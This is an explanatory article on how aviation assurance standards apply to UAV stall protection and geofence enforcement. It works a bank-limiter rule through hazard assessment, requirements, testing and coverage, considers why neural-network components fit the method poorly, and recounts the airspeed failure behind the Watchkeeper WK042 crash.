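# Assuring stall protection and no-fly enforcement in UAVs, and why the method fits learned components poorly

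## Programmed safety functions and the standards that govern them

An uncrewed aircraft (UAV) has no pilot on board. Someone on the ground flies it over a radio link, or its own computer flies it along a route. In both cases, software does some of the jobs that a pilot in a cockpit does by training and habit, including keeping the wing from stalling and keeping the aircraft out of prohibited airspace.

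Engineers usually build stall protection and no-fly enforcement as programmed functions. They write the behaviour as explicit rules, each with a stated reason, and the same inputs and internal state always give the same output. A learned component is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from parameters that a training algorithm has fitted to data. Engineers freeze these parameters before flight.

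Aviation has an established method for assuring programmed functions. Assurance is planned work that justifies confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. The method was developed for airliners, and it depends on a written description of what the software should do.

### Stalls

The lift of a wing is L = ½ρV²S·C_L, where ρ is air density, V is airspeed, S is wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient. C_L depends mostly on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It increases with this angle up to a critical angle, which is around 15 degrees for many wings. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the upper surface and lift falls.

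A wing stalls when its angle of attack gets too large, whatever its speed. But a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to carry its weight W, so each wing has a lowest speed at which level flight is possible: V_stall = √(2W / (ρ·S·C_Lmax)). In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wing has to produce lift of W/cos φ, which raises the stall speed by a factor of 1/√(cos φ). A UAV that stalls at 18 metres per second with its wings level stalls at about 19.3 at 30 degrees of bank, 21.4 at 45 degrees and 25.5 at 60 degrees.

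An autopilot needs a rule against stalling because its ordinary control loops can cause a stall. Suppose the engine loses power while the autopilot is holding altitude. The aircraft slows and starts to sink, so the loop raises the nose to hold height. The larger angle of attack adds drag, which slows the aircraft further, and the loop raises the nose again. A remote pilot can't hear the wind noise drop or feel the controls go slack, as a pilot on board would, and has only on-screen readings, which depend on a working link.

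Stall protection breaks the loop by limiting angle of attack, bank or minimum airspeed. A simple version lowers the nose and gives up altitude once airspeed falls below a set value. It belongs to a wider function, flight envelope protection, which overrides commands whenever speed, angle of attack or load leaves its permitted range. Many small UAVs measure airspeed but have no sensor for angle of attack, so their rule works on a stand-in for the quantity that matters, and it is only as good as the airspeed reading. (Multirotors have no wing to stall in this sense. They still need the other function.)

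### Geofences

No-fly enforcement needs a boundary, a position and an action. The boundary, called a geofence, is a line or volume in airspace that the UAV must stay inside or outside. It is stored as data, typically as a polygon of latitude and longitude points with a floor and a ceiling. The position usually comes from satellite navigation. A simple rule can check the position against the polygon: the software extends a line from the UAV in any fixed direction and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means that the UAV is inside.

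The action is harder, because an aircraft can't stop on the line. A fixed-wing UAV heading straight at a boundary needs room for its reaction delay, the turn itself and the error in its position. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g·tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 110 metres. With one second of delay (25 metres) and 5 metres of position error, the turn has to begin about 140 metres before the boundary, or earlier with a tailwind. Banking at 60 degrees would cut the radius to about 37 metres, but it would also raise the example UAV's stall speed to 25.5 metres per second, so the UAV would stall at 25. A geofence rule that ignores the stall rule can therefore cause a crash, and the engineer has to base the margin on the gentler turn.

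Instead of turning back, the UAV could circle, land immediately or cut its motors. Which of these is safe depends on what is below it. Containment is stricter than a geofence alone because it requires the UAV to stay inside its permitted volume no matter what fails. A geofence routine running inside the autopilot can hardly meet that requirement by itself, since the fault that sends the UAV off course may also disable the routine.

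### Which standard covers what

Professional bodies write the standards for this work, chiefly SAE International and RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which publishes matching texts under its own numbers. The standards have no legal force of their own, but regulators accept them as a means of compliance, which is a way to show that a legal requirement is met. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the software standard, DO-178C, as one such method and lets applicants propose others.

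The top level is system development. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers deciding what functions an aircraft needs, checking that the requirements for those functions are right, and verifying that the design meets the requirements. For a UAV, the decisions to include stall protection and to base it on airspeed are made at this level.

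Safety assessment runs alongside development, under SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). Engineers consider what would happen if each function were lost or misbehaved. Stall protection can fail to act in a real stall, or it can act when there is no stall and push the nose down when the aircraft is close to the ground. A designer who considers only the first failure will make the function trigger too readily, which makes an unwanted dive more likely.

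Below the system level, the applicable standard depends on what engineers are building. DO-178C, which RTCA finished in 2011, covers software. DO-254, from 2000, covers electronic hardware, including programmable chips whose logic engineers write much as they write code. DO-200B covers aeronautical data. A geofence depends on such data more than most functions do, because a wrong digit in one corner of the polygon does as much harm as a wrong line in the program. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) suggests that developers could extend DO-200B to training data as well.

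All of this comes from crewed aviation. SAE International wrote ARP4754B in the context of the rules for large airplanes. It says the document may also apply under the rules for small airplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers, but it lists no UAV rules.

Following DO-178C does not by itself make software safe, contrary to a common misunderstanding. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that the standard leaves implicit. Its conclusion is about safety, but its premises are all about correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements call for. Correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has already put everything that safety needs into the requirements. A team that follows DO-178C may well implement a bad requirement correctly.

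Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons behind the standard's objectives, but often could not find them in the text or its supporting material. The committee behind the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why. The missing reasons matter mainly when a developer cannot meet an objective and wants to argue that other evidence serves the same purpose, because that purpose may not be on record.

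### How bad a failure would be, and how much work that requires

Safety assessment grades failure conditions by the severity of their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large crewed airplanes, uses five categories. As *DesCert* (2022) sets out, each category corresponds to an assurance level from E to A. The level determines how many DO-178C objectives the developer must meet. The counts below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

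| Failure category | Typical effect | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | B | 69 |
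| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | A | 71 |

Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, while moving from C to A adds only nine. Part of the reason is that level D has few objectives for the software's internals. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) notes that the objectives for developing source code and low-level requirements (those detailed enough to write code from) do not apply at D. The number of objectives also doesn't fully reflect the differences between the upper levels. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) points out that the levels differ in independence too, meaning how separate the people who check the work must be from the people who did it.

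Engineers grade the development work on software because the low failure rates they demand of hardware don't suit programming errors. In the chart that Durand and colleagues reproduce from the previous edition of ARP4754, a catastrophic failure has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet would average 0.01 such events in ten million flight hours. Rates like this make sense for parts that wear out or break at random. But a programming error is in every copy from the first flight and appears whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, and no one can test a program for a billion hours. For complex systems, the FAA therefore relies on development assurance, which is evidence of how people looked for errors and what they did about them.

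The level depends on what the software's failure would do on a particular aircraft, so the same airspeed check could be level D on one aircraft and level A on another. If engineers wrongly grade a dangerous function at D in the safety assessment, the developers can meet all 26 objectives for that level and still have done far too little.

The FAA's system safety rule covers a stall warning system that the manufacturer relies on to meet the rules, but not how the wing itself behaves in a stall, which test pilots evaluate. If a manufacturer uses electronics to make up for the wing's aerodynamics, those electronics need a safety assessment like any other system.

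### UAVs and the risk of the operation

These categories don't fit UAVs well. The descriptions of all but the catastrophic category mention flight crew workload, but a UAV has no crew on board. The loss of an airliner nearly always means deaths, whereas the harm from losing a UAV depends on where it is flying, and one that falls into an empty field can hurt nobody.

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) starts from that fact. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it, and regulators in Europe and elsewhere use it for medium-risk operations. The operator first determines a ground risk class from the UAV's size and speed and the number of people underneath, then an air risk class from the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Measures such as flying over fewer people can lower the classes. A table combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level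 (SAIL) from I to VI. For example, a ground risk class of 4 with the second-lowest air risk class gives SAIL III. The SAIL determines how strong the operator's evidence must be for a list of safety objectives covering crew training, maintenance, procedures and aircraft design.

At SAIL I and II the operator needs little or no evidence about system design, and European regulators require a full type certificate, the kind of approval an airliner has, only at SAIL V and VI. Much small-UAV flying doesn't go through SORA at all. In Europe an operator can fly a UAV of less than 25 kilograms in the "open" category without prior authorisation, as long as it stays low, in sight and away from crowds. In the United States a UAV under 55 pounds can do commercial work without an airworthiness certificate. Many small UAVs therefore legally fly with stall protection and geofence code that has no DO-178C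 evidence behind it. The code may be good, but outsiders have no record from which to judge it, and the regulator has decided that they don't need one at this level of risk.

That trade-off is defensible for a two-kilogram aircraft over farmland. It does mean that a rule can be in a UAV's software without anyone having assured it, and manufacturers' descriptions of safety features often show only that the rule is there.

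### What "deterministic" leaves open

The neural networks that anyone proposes to certify for aircraft are deterministic, like conventional flight software, although people often explain the trouble with AI in aircraft by saying they are not. Once training is over and the parameters are frozen, a network is a fixed calculation. Durand and colleagues consider only models that always give the same output for the same input, and Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, reports the FAA's description of the component as "machine-learned, not machine learning". Networks that continue training in flight exist in research, but Durand and colleagues exclude them, as do Dmitriev and colleagues.

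In software assurance, the word also applies to resource use. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, DO-178C evaluators look for deterministic resource consumption, so that the memory and time a program takes are predictable. Frozen networks seem to do rather well by this measure too, because they perform the same multiplications and additions every time, with hardly any branching. The graphics processors that often run them can have unpredictable timing, as Flaherty describes, but a programmed function on the same chip would have the same problem.

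Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* distinguishes programmed functions from learned components by whether they have an "actionable specification", a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to check. In the standard form, if a condition ψ is true when the program starts, a condition φ must be true when it finishes. For the geofence, ψ might be that the UAV is inside the polygon with a valid position, and φ that its commanded path stays inside. Anyone can work out from φ what would count as a violation. Goodloe's contrasting example is a network that classifies pictures of birds. There may be gigabytes of examples, but nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a cardinal. The examples are the only specification, and they don't define the correct label for a picture that isn't among them.

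This also explains why engineers who know that a frozen network is repeatable still call it unpredictable, or even probabilistic. They mean that no document specifies in advance the right answer for a new input, so the best available claim is statistical. Repeatability doesn't help with that, because a network that misreads an image will misread it the same way every time.

The other difference is traceability, a recorded link from each requirement to the code and tests that meet it, and back again. Tracing backward matters as much as tracing forward, because it shows that all the code in the aircraft serves a requirement. With a programmed stall rule, a reviewer can point to the line that compares airspeed with a limit and find the requirement it serves. Durand and colleagues explain that a neural network may have millions of parameters, that different inputs use different subsets of them,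 and that none of them derives from physics or from a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that mapping individual weights to functions is practically impossible.

The line between programmed and learned components is not entirely sharp. Engineers tune the gains of an ordinary autopilot in flight tests, so those gains are numbers fitted to data, and a geofence is itself data. DO-178C has a category, parameter data items, for files that change what a program does without changing the program. Dmitriev and colleagues considered putting a network's weights in this category and ruled it out. A developer who uses such a file has to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. That is feasible for a few dozen polygon corners or a handful of gains, each with a known purpose, but they judge it impossible for a large network. On this reading, weights are a problem mainly because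 there are too many of them and none has an identifiable purpose, and only secondarily because they came from data.

A component can also have a specification without having traceability. Goodloe mentions fuel management, where a network might replace a conventional program simply because it needs less computing power. Engineers already know how to specify that function, so they can test the network against the old requirements even though nobody can say what any one weight is for. Perception lacks both a specification and traceability. When nobody can fully specify a learned autopilot, engineers may still be able to specify a rule for it, such as staying inside a geofence, and check compliance in flight regardless of what produced the commands. Run-time assurance builds on such checks by having a simple assured monitor take over when a less trusted function is about to break a safety limit.

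## A stall-protection rule taken from hazard to test

ArduPilot is free, open-source autopilot software for small UAVs. Its fixed-wing version includes a bank limiter, a rule that stops the aircraft from banking more steeply than its speed allows. The rule takes only a few lines of mathematics, so it is a convenient example for the whole assurance method. ArduPilot's own code is not certified. Its developers' code of conduct states that the software is "NOT certified" for uses where it effectively controls human lives, and bars team members from knowingly helping with such projects (ArduPilot, 2018). The steps below are those a manufacturer would take to certify such a rule.

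### Deriving the limit

A wing that stalls at V_min in level flight stalls at V_min/√(cos φ) in a level turn at bank angle φ, because the load factor, the multiple of the aircraft's weight that the wing has to lift, is 1/cos φ. Solving for the angle gives the steepest bank that the UAV can hold at airspeed V:

φ_max = arccos((V_min / V)²)

Suppose a UAV that stalls at 15 metres per second in level flight is flying at 18. The square of 15/18 is 0.694, which gives a bank limit of 46 degrees. A turn at that angle needs lift of 1.44 times the aircraft's weight, which is the most the wing can produce at 18 metres per second, so a gust or a slight pull-up would stall it. A diagram in the forum post *Flight envelope protection* likewise shows that an aircraft that stalls at 10 metres per second in level flight will stall well above that speed if the load is high enough.

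Engineers therefore add a speed margin. A 10% margin raises V_min to 16.5 metres per second and lowers the bank limit to about 33 degrees. A turn at that angle needs lift of 1.19 times the aircraft's weight, which leaves 0.25 times the weight in reserve.

The margin also has to allow for errors in the airspeed reading. In *Arduplane stall avoidance*, Betker (2014) asked ArduPilot's developers for a stall rule after damaging two aircraft. Andrew Tridgell, one of the developers, replied that the reading on a light foam model may be off by 25% or more. The sensor measures a pressure difference that grows with the square of speed, so the difference is small on a slow aircraft and a given pressure error has a larger effect. An error of 20 pascals shifts the reading by about 5% at 18 metres per second and by less than 1% at 50.

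A 10% margin covers an airspeed reading that is up to 10% too high. If the sensor reads 25% too high, a UAV that shows 18 metres per second is flying at 14.4 and will stall with its wings level. A bigger margin makes the aircraft less manoeuvrable. With the 30% margin that pilots often use, V_min would be 19.5 metres per second, and the formula would allow no bank at 18.

ArduPilot's *Stall Prevention* describes two ways the software protects against a stall. In modes where it controls bank, it limits the demanded bank to what is safe at the current airspeed. In modes where it also controls the throttle, it raises the minimum airspeed to what the demanded turn needs, then adds power or lowers the nose to reach it. In the example UAV, a turn at 45 degrees of bank needs 19.6 metres per second, including the 10% margin. The limiter always leaves 25 degrees of bank available, however low the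 airspeed estimate, so that the aircraft can still manoeuvre if the estimate is badly wrong.

A crash on PX4, a different open-source autopilot, fits these numbers closely. *[Help] Autoland issue* describes an automatic landing in which the motor cut out just before touchdown and the aircraft slowed to its stall speed of about 15 metres per second. The autopilot then commanded almost 45 degrees of bank to line up with the runway. A level turn at that angle needs 17.8 metres per second, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The same aircraft had flown such turns without trouble above 20 metres per second. This is one user's account of one log. A limiter with a 25-degree floor might not have saved the aircraft, since even that bank needs 15.8 metres per second.

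### What the function could do wrong

The safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment, which engineers carry out for each phase of flight before anyone chooses sensors or writes code.

If the limiter is lost, the autopilot can command a turn that stalls the wing. This is most dangerous in the last turn before landing, which is ArduPilot's example, because the aircraft is slowing down, the turn is often sharp, and there is little height in which to recover.

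If the limiter acts when it shouldn't, the UAV turns too wide. At 18 metres per second, the turn radius is about 51 metres at 33 degrees of bank and 71 metres at 25. The extra 20 metres could take the UAV across a geofence. A limit of zero would be worse, because the UAV could not turn at all and would fly straight out of its permitted airspace. That is a good reason for the 25-degree floor, but below 15.8 metres per second the floor permits a turn that stalls the example wing. Whoever chooses the floor is judging that a UAV that cannot turn is more dangerous than one that might stall while turning.

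The developers who answered Betker reasoned in much the same way about a different rule, which would lower the nose whenever airspeed fell too far. Betker preferred a hard landing to a spin. Jonathan Challinger objected that the rule could turn a harmless sensor failure into a crash. Tridgell added that a stall usually costs the owner of a model a few hundred dollars, while an autopilot that forces the nose down on a false reading could injure someone on the ground.

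For FBWA, the mode in which many people hand-fly, Tridgell chose a protection that doesn't use the airspeed sensor. As the pilot closes the throttle, the autopilot lowers the nose slightly, by at most 2 degrees by default. This protection is weaker, but a bad airspeed reading can't trigger it. He had also noticed that stalls were becoming more common, and he suspected that a new automatic tuning feature was the cause. Badly tuned aircraft had tended to drop their noses when the pilot cut the power, whereas well-tuned ones held them up until the wing stalled.

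A hazard assessment also has to decide whether the remote pilot could rescue the aircraft. *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lets designers count on a pilot's correction if the pilot has the information and the time, and needs no exceptional skill. A stall in a low turn with a false airspeed on the screen does not qualify, because the pilot lacks at least the information and the time.

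### Failure category and assurance level under Light-UAS.2510

Light-UAS.2510 is the paragraph on equipment and systems in Light-UAS, EASA's design requirements for UAVs in medium- and high-risk operations. According to EASA's consultation draft, *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2023), designers must minimise hazards from probable failures, meaning those that each UAV is likely to meet at least once in its life, and make it reasonable to expect that no single failure will be catastrophic. At SAIL IV, the UAV also needs a way to detect, announce and manage failures that would lead to a hazard.

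For SAIL IV, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) starts from a rate of about one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours from all causes. No more than one in a hundred of those events should kill anyone, so a crash normally counts as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The document allots a tenth of the overall rate to technical failures, or about one loss of control per 100,000 hours. EASA requires applicants to calculate this figure only if their qualitative assessment is inconclusive.

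At SAIL IV, a single failure is allowed to have a hazardous result if it happens only about once in a million hours. The 2023 draft was stricter over populated areas, where it did not allow any single failure to cause a loss of control unless the applicant could show that nobody was likely to die.

For software at SAIL IV, EASA accepts the level C objectives wherever a development error could directly cause loss of control, meaning that the error is enough by itself. An error in the limiter is enough if the route planner commands steep turns and relies on the limiter to reduce them. If the planner never commands a turn that the planned speed can't support, two errors have to coincide, and the limiter may not need software assurance of its own. That argument only works if the planner and limiter are sufficiently independent, which is hard to show for two routines in the same autopilot.

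At SAIL V and VI, EASA expects the loss of a UAV to kill someone even inside its permitted airspace, unless the operator has reduced the risk, for example by keeping uninvolved people away from the landing area. A limiter failure that leads to a crash therefore counts as catastrophic. The table gives the highest acceptable probability per flight hour and the assurance level for each category.

| | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
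|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL V | 10⁻⁴, level D | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁷, level B |
| SAIL VI | 10⁻⁴, level D | 10⁻⁶, level C | 10⁻⁸, level B |

The levels are one step lower than those for a large airplane, on which a catastrophic failure requires level A. But the definition of catastrophic is stricter, since one expected death is enough to make a failure catastrophic. At both SAILs, no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare.

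Envelope protection also has its own paragraph, Light-UAS.2528. EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS* lists accepted material for it at SAIL III and IV. A manufacturer that meets a specific paragraph like this must still complete the safety assessment under 2510. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 means of compliance covers artificial intelligence (AI), and in the later one EASA advises applicants who plan to use AI to contact the agency early.

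### Why one airspeed sensor may not be enough

Engineers use a fault tree to check whether a design meets these numbers. They put the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. If either of two failures is enough to cause the event, they add the probabilities, and if both have to happen, they multiply them.

In this example, the top event is a stall in a turn because the airspeed reading is too high. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Once in 10,000 flight hours, a sensor starts to read much too high without anyone noticing. One in ten of the affected hours includes a turn slow and steep enough to stall the wing.

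With one sensor, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. At SAIL IV, that is ten times the rate EASA expects of a single hazardous failure, and it equals the entire allowance for technical causes. At SAIL V and VI, the rule forbids the one-sensor design however low this probability is, because a single failure leads to a catastrophe.

Now add a second sensor and have the software compare the two. If they disagree, the software can't tell which is right, but it can alert the pilot and fall back to 25 degrees of bank. A dangerous turn now requires both sensors to read too high in the same hour. If they fail independently, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹, which would satisfy even SAIL VI. (This also assumes one-hour flights, with a check before each that both sensors work. A fault that had gone unnoticed in one sensor for weeks would raise the figure.)

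The two probes probably don't fail independently, because identical probes on the same wing fly through the same ice and may share a power supply. Suppose that one failure in twenty affects both. These shared failures contribute 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the independent figure and five times the SAIL V limit. EASA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so identical probes that ice up together could fail the rule regardless of the calculated probability.

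The better second source measures something else, such as angle of attack, using a vane. In the discussion that Betker started, Nelson Henderson suggested satellite navigation as the backup. It is independent, but it measures speed over the ground, so in a tailwind of 5 metres per second it would show 23 metres per second for a UAV flying at an airspeed of 18. The autopilot can correct for wind, but Tridgell reported that the wind estimate often wasn't very accurate, and that protection based on it would trigger far too often.

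The engineers' decisions here become requirements. If the calculation shows that the aircraft needs two dissimilar sensors, the software must read both, compare them and respond sensibly when they disagree.

### Requirements, code and reviews

Software work under DO-178C begins with plans, in which the developer sets out how the team will write, check and store everything. The system requirements then become high-level software requirements. For the limiter there might be three:

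- With a valid airspeed, limit the commanded bank so that airspeed stays at least 10% above the stall speed in the turn.
- Never reduce the limit below 25 degrees.
- With no valid airspeed, set the limit to 25 degrees and alert the remote pilot.

The 10%, the 25 degrees and the stall speed each need a recorded reason. ArduPilot leaves the stall speed setting to the user, and Paul Riseborough, another of its developers, warned in the reply to Betker that most users would need a simple calculator to get it right. In the forum thread *APM:Plane responds very poorly to a stall*, a reader of one flight log concluded that the owner had set the minimum airspeed too low for the aircraft. The measured speed never fell to that minimum, so the protection did not activate. For a certified UAV, the manufacturer would measure the stall speed in flight tests and prevent users from changing it. It would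 also have to deal with the setting that turns off ArduPilot's whole function.

The low-level requirements come next, and one of them has to deal with a trap in the formula. If airspeed drops below V_min, then (V_min/V)² is greater than 1, and no angle has a cosine greater than 1. Many programming languages return a special value here, "not a number", and any comparison with it comes out false. A line that cuts the demanded bank "if it is greater than the limit" would then do nothing, and the limiter would disappear exactly when the aircraft was slowest. The low-level requirement therefore tells the programmer to check for low speed before using the formula:

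```
if airspeed is not valid:   limit = 25
else if V <= V_min:         limit = 25
else:                       limit = max(25, arccos((V_min / V)^2))

if demand > limit:          demand = limit
if demand < -limit:         demand = -limit
```

This check is what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, because it comes from how the designers chose to do the calculation and not from the high-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that developers have to report derived requirements to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment. Only the safety team can judge whether returning 25 degrees at low speed is safe for the aircraft as a whole, even though the software team might think it harmless.

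Reviewers then check each layer against the one above it, looking for conflicting or untestable requirements and for code that has no requirement behind it. Here they might look closely at the arccos line, because most programming languages return angles in radians, and 33 degrees is 0.57 radians. Without a conversion, the code would compare 0.57 with 25, choose 25 and hold the UAV to 25 degrees at every speed. The UAV would fly safely in most conditions but always turn too wide, so nobody might notice the error in flight for a long time.

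### Tests and structural coverage

Testing every possible input is impractical even for these few lines. If airspeed and demanded bank are both 32-bit numbers, testing all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ or so combinations at a million per second would take more than half a million years. EASA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but does not regard any system that contains software as simple.

Testers therefore derive their cases from the requirements, without looking at how the programmer met them. Some cases use ordinary values, such as a speed of 18 metres per second, where a demand for 40 degrees should be reduced to about 33 and a demand for 20 should stay unchanged. The first of these tests would expose the missing conversion from radians. Other cases use values at or beyond the edges. At 17 metres per second the formula gives about 20 degrees, so the answer should be 25. The answer should also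 be 25 at 16 metres per second and at zero, and these two tests would expose a missing low-speed check.

Tests of this kind cannot reveal a missing requirement. In the forum thread *Can someone please explain why my wing turns into a stall*, an ArduPilot user had switched stall prevention on, cut the throttle and held the nose fully up, and the aircraft stalled. Another user replied that the function was never meant to prevent that manoeuvre. The limiter restricts bank angle, so it has nothing to limit when the wings are level, and an aircraft that stalls this way could still pass every test of the limiter.

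After running the requirement-based tests, engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the purpose is to find code that the tests missed, because it may do something unintended or point to a gap in the requirements or the tests. For example, a programmer might have left in a line that disables the limiter above 30 metres per second, for use on a test flight. No requirement mentions the line, so no test reaches it, and the coverage report shows that it never ran. Someone then has to find out why the line is there, and it would be a mistake to write a test just to make it run.

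At level C, DO-178C requires tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The decisions in the limiter have one condition each, so MC/DC asks for nothing extra there. A rule that lowers the nose is a better illustration. Suppose the UAV has a vane for angle of attack, and the rule acts when this is true:

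airspeed valid AND (speed low OR angle of attack high)

Three conditions make eight combinations. Statement coverage needs one test, in which the nose goes down, and decision coverage needs two. MC/DC needs four, for instance these:

| Test | Airspeed valid | Speed low | Angle of attack high | Nose goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
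| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the airspeed is valid, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate low speed in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate angle of attack. In general, a decision with N independent conditions needs at least N + 1 tests, instead of the 2ᴺ needed to test every combination. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

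The rule in this example has a flaw that the four tests miss. If the airspeed sensor fails, the rule also ignores a high angle of attack, although the vane may be working. The designers probably meant "(airspeed valid AND speed low) OR angle of attack high". The two versions differ only when the airspeed is invalid and the angle of attack is high, and none of the four tests covers that case. A different set of four would have included it, so whether full MC/DC catches a misplaced bracket depends on which cases the testers pick. A test written from the requirement "act on a high angle of attack even without airspeed" would always catch the error, but only if someone had written that requirement.

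EASA's table for SAIL V and VI goes no higher than level B, so DO-178C would not require MC/DC for this rule on any UAV that follows the table. Tests 1 and 2 would be enough for decision coverage, and neither uses the vane. At level B, only tests written from the requirements would check the angle-of-attack condition.

### Does following the process show that the software is safe?

EASA's table puts a probability and an assurance level in the same cell, but meeting the level B objectives does not show that software on a SAIL V aircraft fails less than once in ten million hours. A team that meets them all has plans, reviews, test results and coverage reports. None of these measures how often the software fails, and no known formula derives a failure rate from them. Critics of process-based certification object that it only documents the work done, when a safety case needs a failure rate.

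Part of the answer is that EASA distinguishes errors from failures. An error may cause a failure but is not one itself. On this reading, the 10⁻⁷ objective applies to failures such as a broken sensor, and level B applies to errors such as the missing conversion from radians, which the work aims to remove.

This answers the charge of confusion but only part of the objection, because someone under the flight path is at risk from both kinds of fault. The fault tree above has no entry for a programming error. Engineers normally leave such entries out once the software has met its assurance level, in effect adding zero for software. They justify this by the assurance level, which remains a judgement.

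Service history could in principle supply the missing number. If a fleet flies T hours without a failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/T. Showing a rate of one in 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred UAVs that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need three years to reach that total, 300 years for the SAIL V catastrophic limit, and 3,000 years for SAIL VI. Flight hours also overstate the evidence for a function like the limiter, because it acts only in slow, steep turns and long straight flights hardly test it. A change to the software also weakens the case for counting earlier hours.

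EASA's use of service history roughly follows this arithmetic. At SAIL IV, EASA accepts service history as support for a claim that a system's failure is less than probable. At SAIL V and VI, it accepts service history for major failures if the system is similar to one already in use, but hazardous and catastrophic failures require both qualitative and quantitative analysis of the design. In each case, the applicant must own the data or have an agreement with the owner, and show that the design and operating conditions are closely similar. ArduPilot's hobby flights would be hard to use this way because they involve many airframes and settings, and no one keeps a full count of hours and crashes.

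So for the most severe failures, service history can't replace the process, and the process doesn't produce a failure rate. The case for the process is stronger when it rests on the particular mistakes the process catches. For the limiter, an edge-value test finds the missing low-speed check, an ordinary test finds the radians error, and a coverage report shows the leftover line. Clean results from all three are good evidence that these mistakes are absent, but they can't show how many other kinds of mistake nobody thought to look for.

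The choice of level is less well founded. In its 2023 draft for SAIL IV, EASA said that functions whose errors could directly cause loss of control should meet level C. In the final version, it asks for an "appropriate level of rigor" and accepts level C, but allows that less might be enough. Nobody can say how much safer level C software is than level D, so EASA can't calculate which level is enough. It has to judge how much checking a given risk deserves, and an applicant can argue for a different method.

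## Watchkeeper: envelope protection acting on false airspeed

On 3 February 2017 a British Army Watchkeeper UAV, tail number WK042, stalled and fell into Cardigan Bay, off the west coast of Wales. It had two airspeed probes of different designs, software that compared their readings, and envelope protection against stalls. The protection activated more than thirty times in the last ten minutes of the flight but did not respond when the wing stalled, because the flight computer was using an airspeed that was much too high. A three-member military panel reconstructed the flight in the UK Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018).

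WK042 was a Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance aircraft that weighs up to 500 kilograms and has a wingspan of nearly 11 metres. Thales, the prime contractor, was flying it from West Wales Airport to test a new de-icing system. Operators on the ground can send a Watchkeeper to a given point or height, but they cannot fly it by hand, because only the onboard computer moves the control surfaces. On most aircraft, a pilot who sees a nonsensical airspeed can switch off the autopilot, hold the aircraft level and use a known safe power setting. The panel noted that the Hermes 450, a similar UAV from the same designer, Elbit, has a manual mode that allows this.

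### Four sensors on two probes

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Openings that face away from the flow measure the static pressure of the surrounding air. The computer calculates airspeed from the difference between the two, which is the dynamic pressure, ½ρV².

Watchkeeper has one probe on the nose and another on the left side of the fuselage. Two air data units each measure the total pressure from both probes, which makes four total-pressure sensors. If one sensor breaks, three good ones remain. But a blocked probe corrupts two sensors, and two blocked probes corrupt all four.

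When one probe is blocked, the readings split two against two, so a vote can't identify the correct pair. The computer therefore calculates a reference value from the pitch angle, throttle, engine speed and air density. It compares the four measurements with each other and with the reference, disqualifies any that are too far off, and averages the rest. If it disqualifies one, two or three sensors, the crew sees a caution.

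If the computer disqualifies all four, it goes back to using their average, despite having rejected them. It can switch to estimates of angle of attack and sideslip when it has no good measurements, but it always takes airspeed from the pressure sensors.

The rule is easier to defend when the reference value is wrong. An engine problem, for example, could break the usual relation between throttle and speed, and the computer would then disqualify four good sensors whose average was correct. The rule fails when both probes are blocked at the same time, which the designers considered highly improbable.

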